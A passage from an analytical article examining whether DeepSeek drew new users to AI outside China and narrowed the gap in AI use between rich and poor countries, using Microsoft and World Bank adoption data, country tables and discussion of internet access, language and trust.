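The share of people using only other services fell by about 6 points, while the share using any AI service rose by about 8. So of every 100 DeepSeek users in China, roughly 57 were additional AI users, and 43 had either switched from another service on Microsoft's list or added DeepSeek to it. With Misra and colleagues' peak of 20 percent, about 67 of the 100 would be additional users.

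These estimates may be too high, because Microsoft would count a person who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek as new to AI, and because some people would have started using AI that year without DeepSeek. Still, about 80 million people would have to have switched from Doubao to account for the whole 8-point rise.

DeepSeek seems to have had a different effect in the United States. Within days of R1's release, its app overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app on Apple's American App Store, yet the American AI User Share stayed at about 25 percent. Most of the Americans who tried it had probably used a chatbot before. Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers, though, so they wouldn't count people who tried DeepSeek only on an iPhone.

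In African countries, DeepSeek could have attracted people new to AI or people who already used other services. ChatGPT was available in most of these countries, as in the United States, but far fewer people were already using AI. No before-and-after series has been published for any African country. Microsoft might be able to answer the question by using its telemetry to check, for example, how many DeepSeek users in Ethiopia had visited none of the other 18 services in the previous few months.

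Even without that evidence, we can put an upper limit on DeepSeek's effect, because it can't have added more AI users than it has. At most about 1.2 percent of working-age Ethiopians used it in late 2025, so even if all of them were new to AI, it raised Ethiopia's AI User Share by no more than about 1.2 points. The country was still about 18 points below the average for the North. In Belarus, DeepSeek could have added at most 4.7 points.

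DeepSeek's users in rich countries also matter for the gap. Suppose DeepSeek had 5 percent of the market in the North and 9 percent in the South outside China. About 1.2 percent of working-age people in each region would use it, because AI use is much more common in the North. The gap would be the same size as if DeepSeek didn't exist, even if all of these people were new to AI.

Website traffic shows a similar pattern. The World Bank economists estimate that 44 percent of DeepSeek's visits in April 2025 came from high-income countries, which have only about a sixth of the world's people. Their data on China are poor, so the true percentage is probably lower. But outside China, visits per person were clearly higher in rich countries than in poor ones.

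### Did AI use grow faster where DeepSeek is popular?

If DeepSeek were drawing many new people to AI outside China, total AI use should have grown unusually fast in the countries where its market share is highest. The table combines the January and May country tables and includes Kazakhstan and South Korea for comparison.

| Country or group | DeepSeek's market share | Change in AI User Share, second half of 2025 (points) | Change, first quarter of 2026 (points) | Growth from first half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 |
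|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | +0.9 | +0.1 | 6% |
| Belarus | 56% | +0.8 | +1.2 | 28% |
| Cuba | 49% | +0.4 | +0.6 | 18% |
| Russia | 43% | +0.4 | +1.5 | 25% |
| Iran | about 25% | +1.1 | +1.9 | 31% |
| Syria | about 23% | +0.4 | +0.4 | 12% |
| Ethiopia | 11–18% | +0.4 | +0.8 | 19% |
| Zimbabwe | 11–17% | +0.6 | +0.9 | 23% |
| Kazakhstan | at most 17% | +1.1 | +2.2 | 26% |
| South Korea | minimal | +4.8 | +6.4 | 43% |
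| Global South | no figure | +1.0 | +1.3 | 18% |
| Global North | no figure | +1.8 | +2.8 | 20% |

In the second half of 2025, the period covered by DeepSeek's published market shares, AI use rose by less than the Global South's average of 1 percentage point in every country with a high DeepSeek share except Iran. Most of these countries started from a low base, so even fast relative growth would add few points. In relative terms, AI use grew faster in Belarus, Iran and Zimbabwe than in the Global South as a whole, and more slowly in Russia, Syria and Ethiopia.

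The results looked better for DeepSeek in early 2026, when three of its ten strongest markets, Iran, Belarus and Russia, were among the fifteen economies on Microsoft's list where AI use grew fastest. A random choice of fifteen economies would include one of those ten markets on average, so this is slight evidence in DeepSeek's favour. However, Microsoft's data for Iran and Russia are weak.

AI use grew about as fast in nearby countries as in Russia, which is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek caused Russia's growth. Use grew by 25 percent in Russia and 26 percent in Kazakhstan, where ChatGPT is available and DeepSeek's market share is much smaller. It also grew by about 26 percent in Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. Many people in all three Central Asian countries speak Russian. A change that affected the whole region, such as chatbots getting better at Russian, would explain this pattern better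 than DeepSeek does.

Across the countries in the table, DeepSeek's market share does not reliably predict how fast AI use grew. Growth was slowest in China, where DeepSeek's share is largest, and fastest in South Korea, where Microsoft found that hardly anyone had adopted DeepSeek.

Microsoft's researchers also called better support for local languages one of the main drivers of the growth in Asia, where twelve of the fifteen countries are, and didn't mention DeepSeek. Their best evidence came from Japan. In tests of general knowledge, the difference between English and Japanese scores shrank from 20 points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4o. Japan's AI User Share then rose from 16.7 percent in early 2025 to 22.5 percent a year later.

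This explanation is less well supported for the other countries. The researchers relied on MMMLU, a test with the same questions in 14 languages. These include Japanese, Korean and Spanish but not Russian, Persian, Thai, Turkish or Kazakh, so the test covers the main language of only three of the fifteen countries. Models may well have improved in Persian too, but MMMLU doesn't measure that.

The figures for late 2025 also can't rule out an earlier jump. If people in Belarus rushed to DeepSeek in February 2025, as people in China did, most of the increase would already be in the 7.6 percent that Microsoft reported for the first half of the year.

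### What can't a free chatbot fix?

In May Microsoft published figures for the electricity, internet access and digital skills that it said the Global South lacked. The table's last row, which does not come from Microsoft, estimates the share of internet users who use AI by dividing AI User Share by internet access.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
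| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| AI users as a percentage of internet users | 30.5% | 23.4% |

Internet access accounts for about half of the gap. If the South had the North's internet access rate of 90.1 percent, and the newly connected people used AI as often as those already online, the South's AI User Share would be about 21 percent and the gap would be 6.4 points instead of 12.1. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

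The 48.2 percent figure may overstate how many people in the South have digital skills. Microsoft's source is a dataset on "internet users" with basic information skills, so the figure could be a share of internet users rather than of everyone. In that case, fewer than a third of people in the South would have the skills.

The World Bank reached a similar view in October 2026. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, it said technology "is no longer the biggest bottleneck" because cloud services have already made powerful tools cheaper and easier to get. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are still offline, so replacing a $20-a-month chatbot with a free one doesn't help them.

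Misra and colleagues also argued that limited access holds poorer countries back more than lack of interest does. Among economies with individual estimates, 9 percent of working-age people used AI in the 15 with the lowest internet access, compared with 17 percent across the whole group. But among people with internet access, 23 percent used AI in those 15 economies, compared with 20 percent in the others. In Zambia, the figure was 34 percent.

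The finding suggests demand, but the 3-point lead is fragile. The researchers divided AI use among people aged 15 to 64 by internet access among people of all ages. In a young country, many of those offline are small children, so this method makes AI use among connected adults look higher than it is. The comparison group also includes many middle-income countries, and a small country counts as much as a large one. Internet users in the South are less likely to use AI than those in the North, as the last row of the table shows. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly.

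Lavista Ferres also thinks poor infrastructure and skills will hold the Global South back. In a special edition of *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, he said some countries there would eventually "hit a wall", though he didn't think any had yet.

Zambia gives a rough idea of where such a limit might be. By Misra and colleagues' figures, about 34 percent of Zambians are online. If they used AI as widely as people in the United Arab Emirates do, Zambia's AI User Share would be about 25 percent. That is nearly twice the 13.1 percent Microsoft reported for early 2026, so use can still grow a lot without more people coming online. But 25 percent is below the current average for the North, and no chatbot could raise the share much further until more Zambians were online.

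Most people in the South who don't use AI are already online. About 66 percent of the population has internet access and 15 percent uses AI, which leaves roughly half connected but not using it. If a quarter of that group started using AI and use in the North didn't change, the 12.1-point gap would close. This is the strongest reason to think that DeepSeek, or any other chatbot, could narrow the gap.

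Price probably doesn't stop most of these people, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot also have free versions. Language may be a bigger obstacle. Lavista Ferres said on the podcast that about half of web content is in English, and that models are still useless in some countries because developers haven't trained them on the languages people speak there.

He also said that adoption "is not difficult" once a country has the infrastructure, but his own American data cast doubt on this. Rural Americans use AI at about half the rate of people in cities, and many counties have lower usage than many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, even though they have electricity and internet access. Lavista Ferres said he didn't know why. Smith pointed out that rural Americans also trust AI less, which Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith presented as a hypothesis still to test. If distrust does keep people with internet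 access from using AI, a free chatbot won't do much to raise adoption among them, in Zambia or the rural United States.

DeepSeek's open weights might help people with poor connections more than its chatbot does. The World Bank expects developing countries to gain most from adapting existing AI systems to local languages and needs, including through "small AI", modest tools built for one task. Some of these tools already help farmers, teachers and health workers where bandwidth and computing power are limited. A clinic could run one on a laptop using a small distilled DeepSeek model, though Microsoft's figures would not include that use.

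Microsoft counts anyone who has used AI once, so a smaller gap in AI User Share also wouldn't mean that poorer countries were getting as much out of it as richer ones. According to the World Bank, 23 percent of formal businesses in India say they use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States. The difference is wider for advanced uses.
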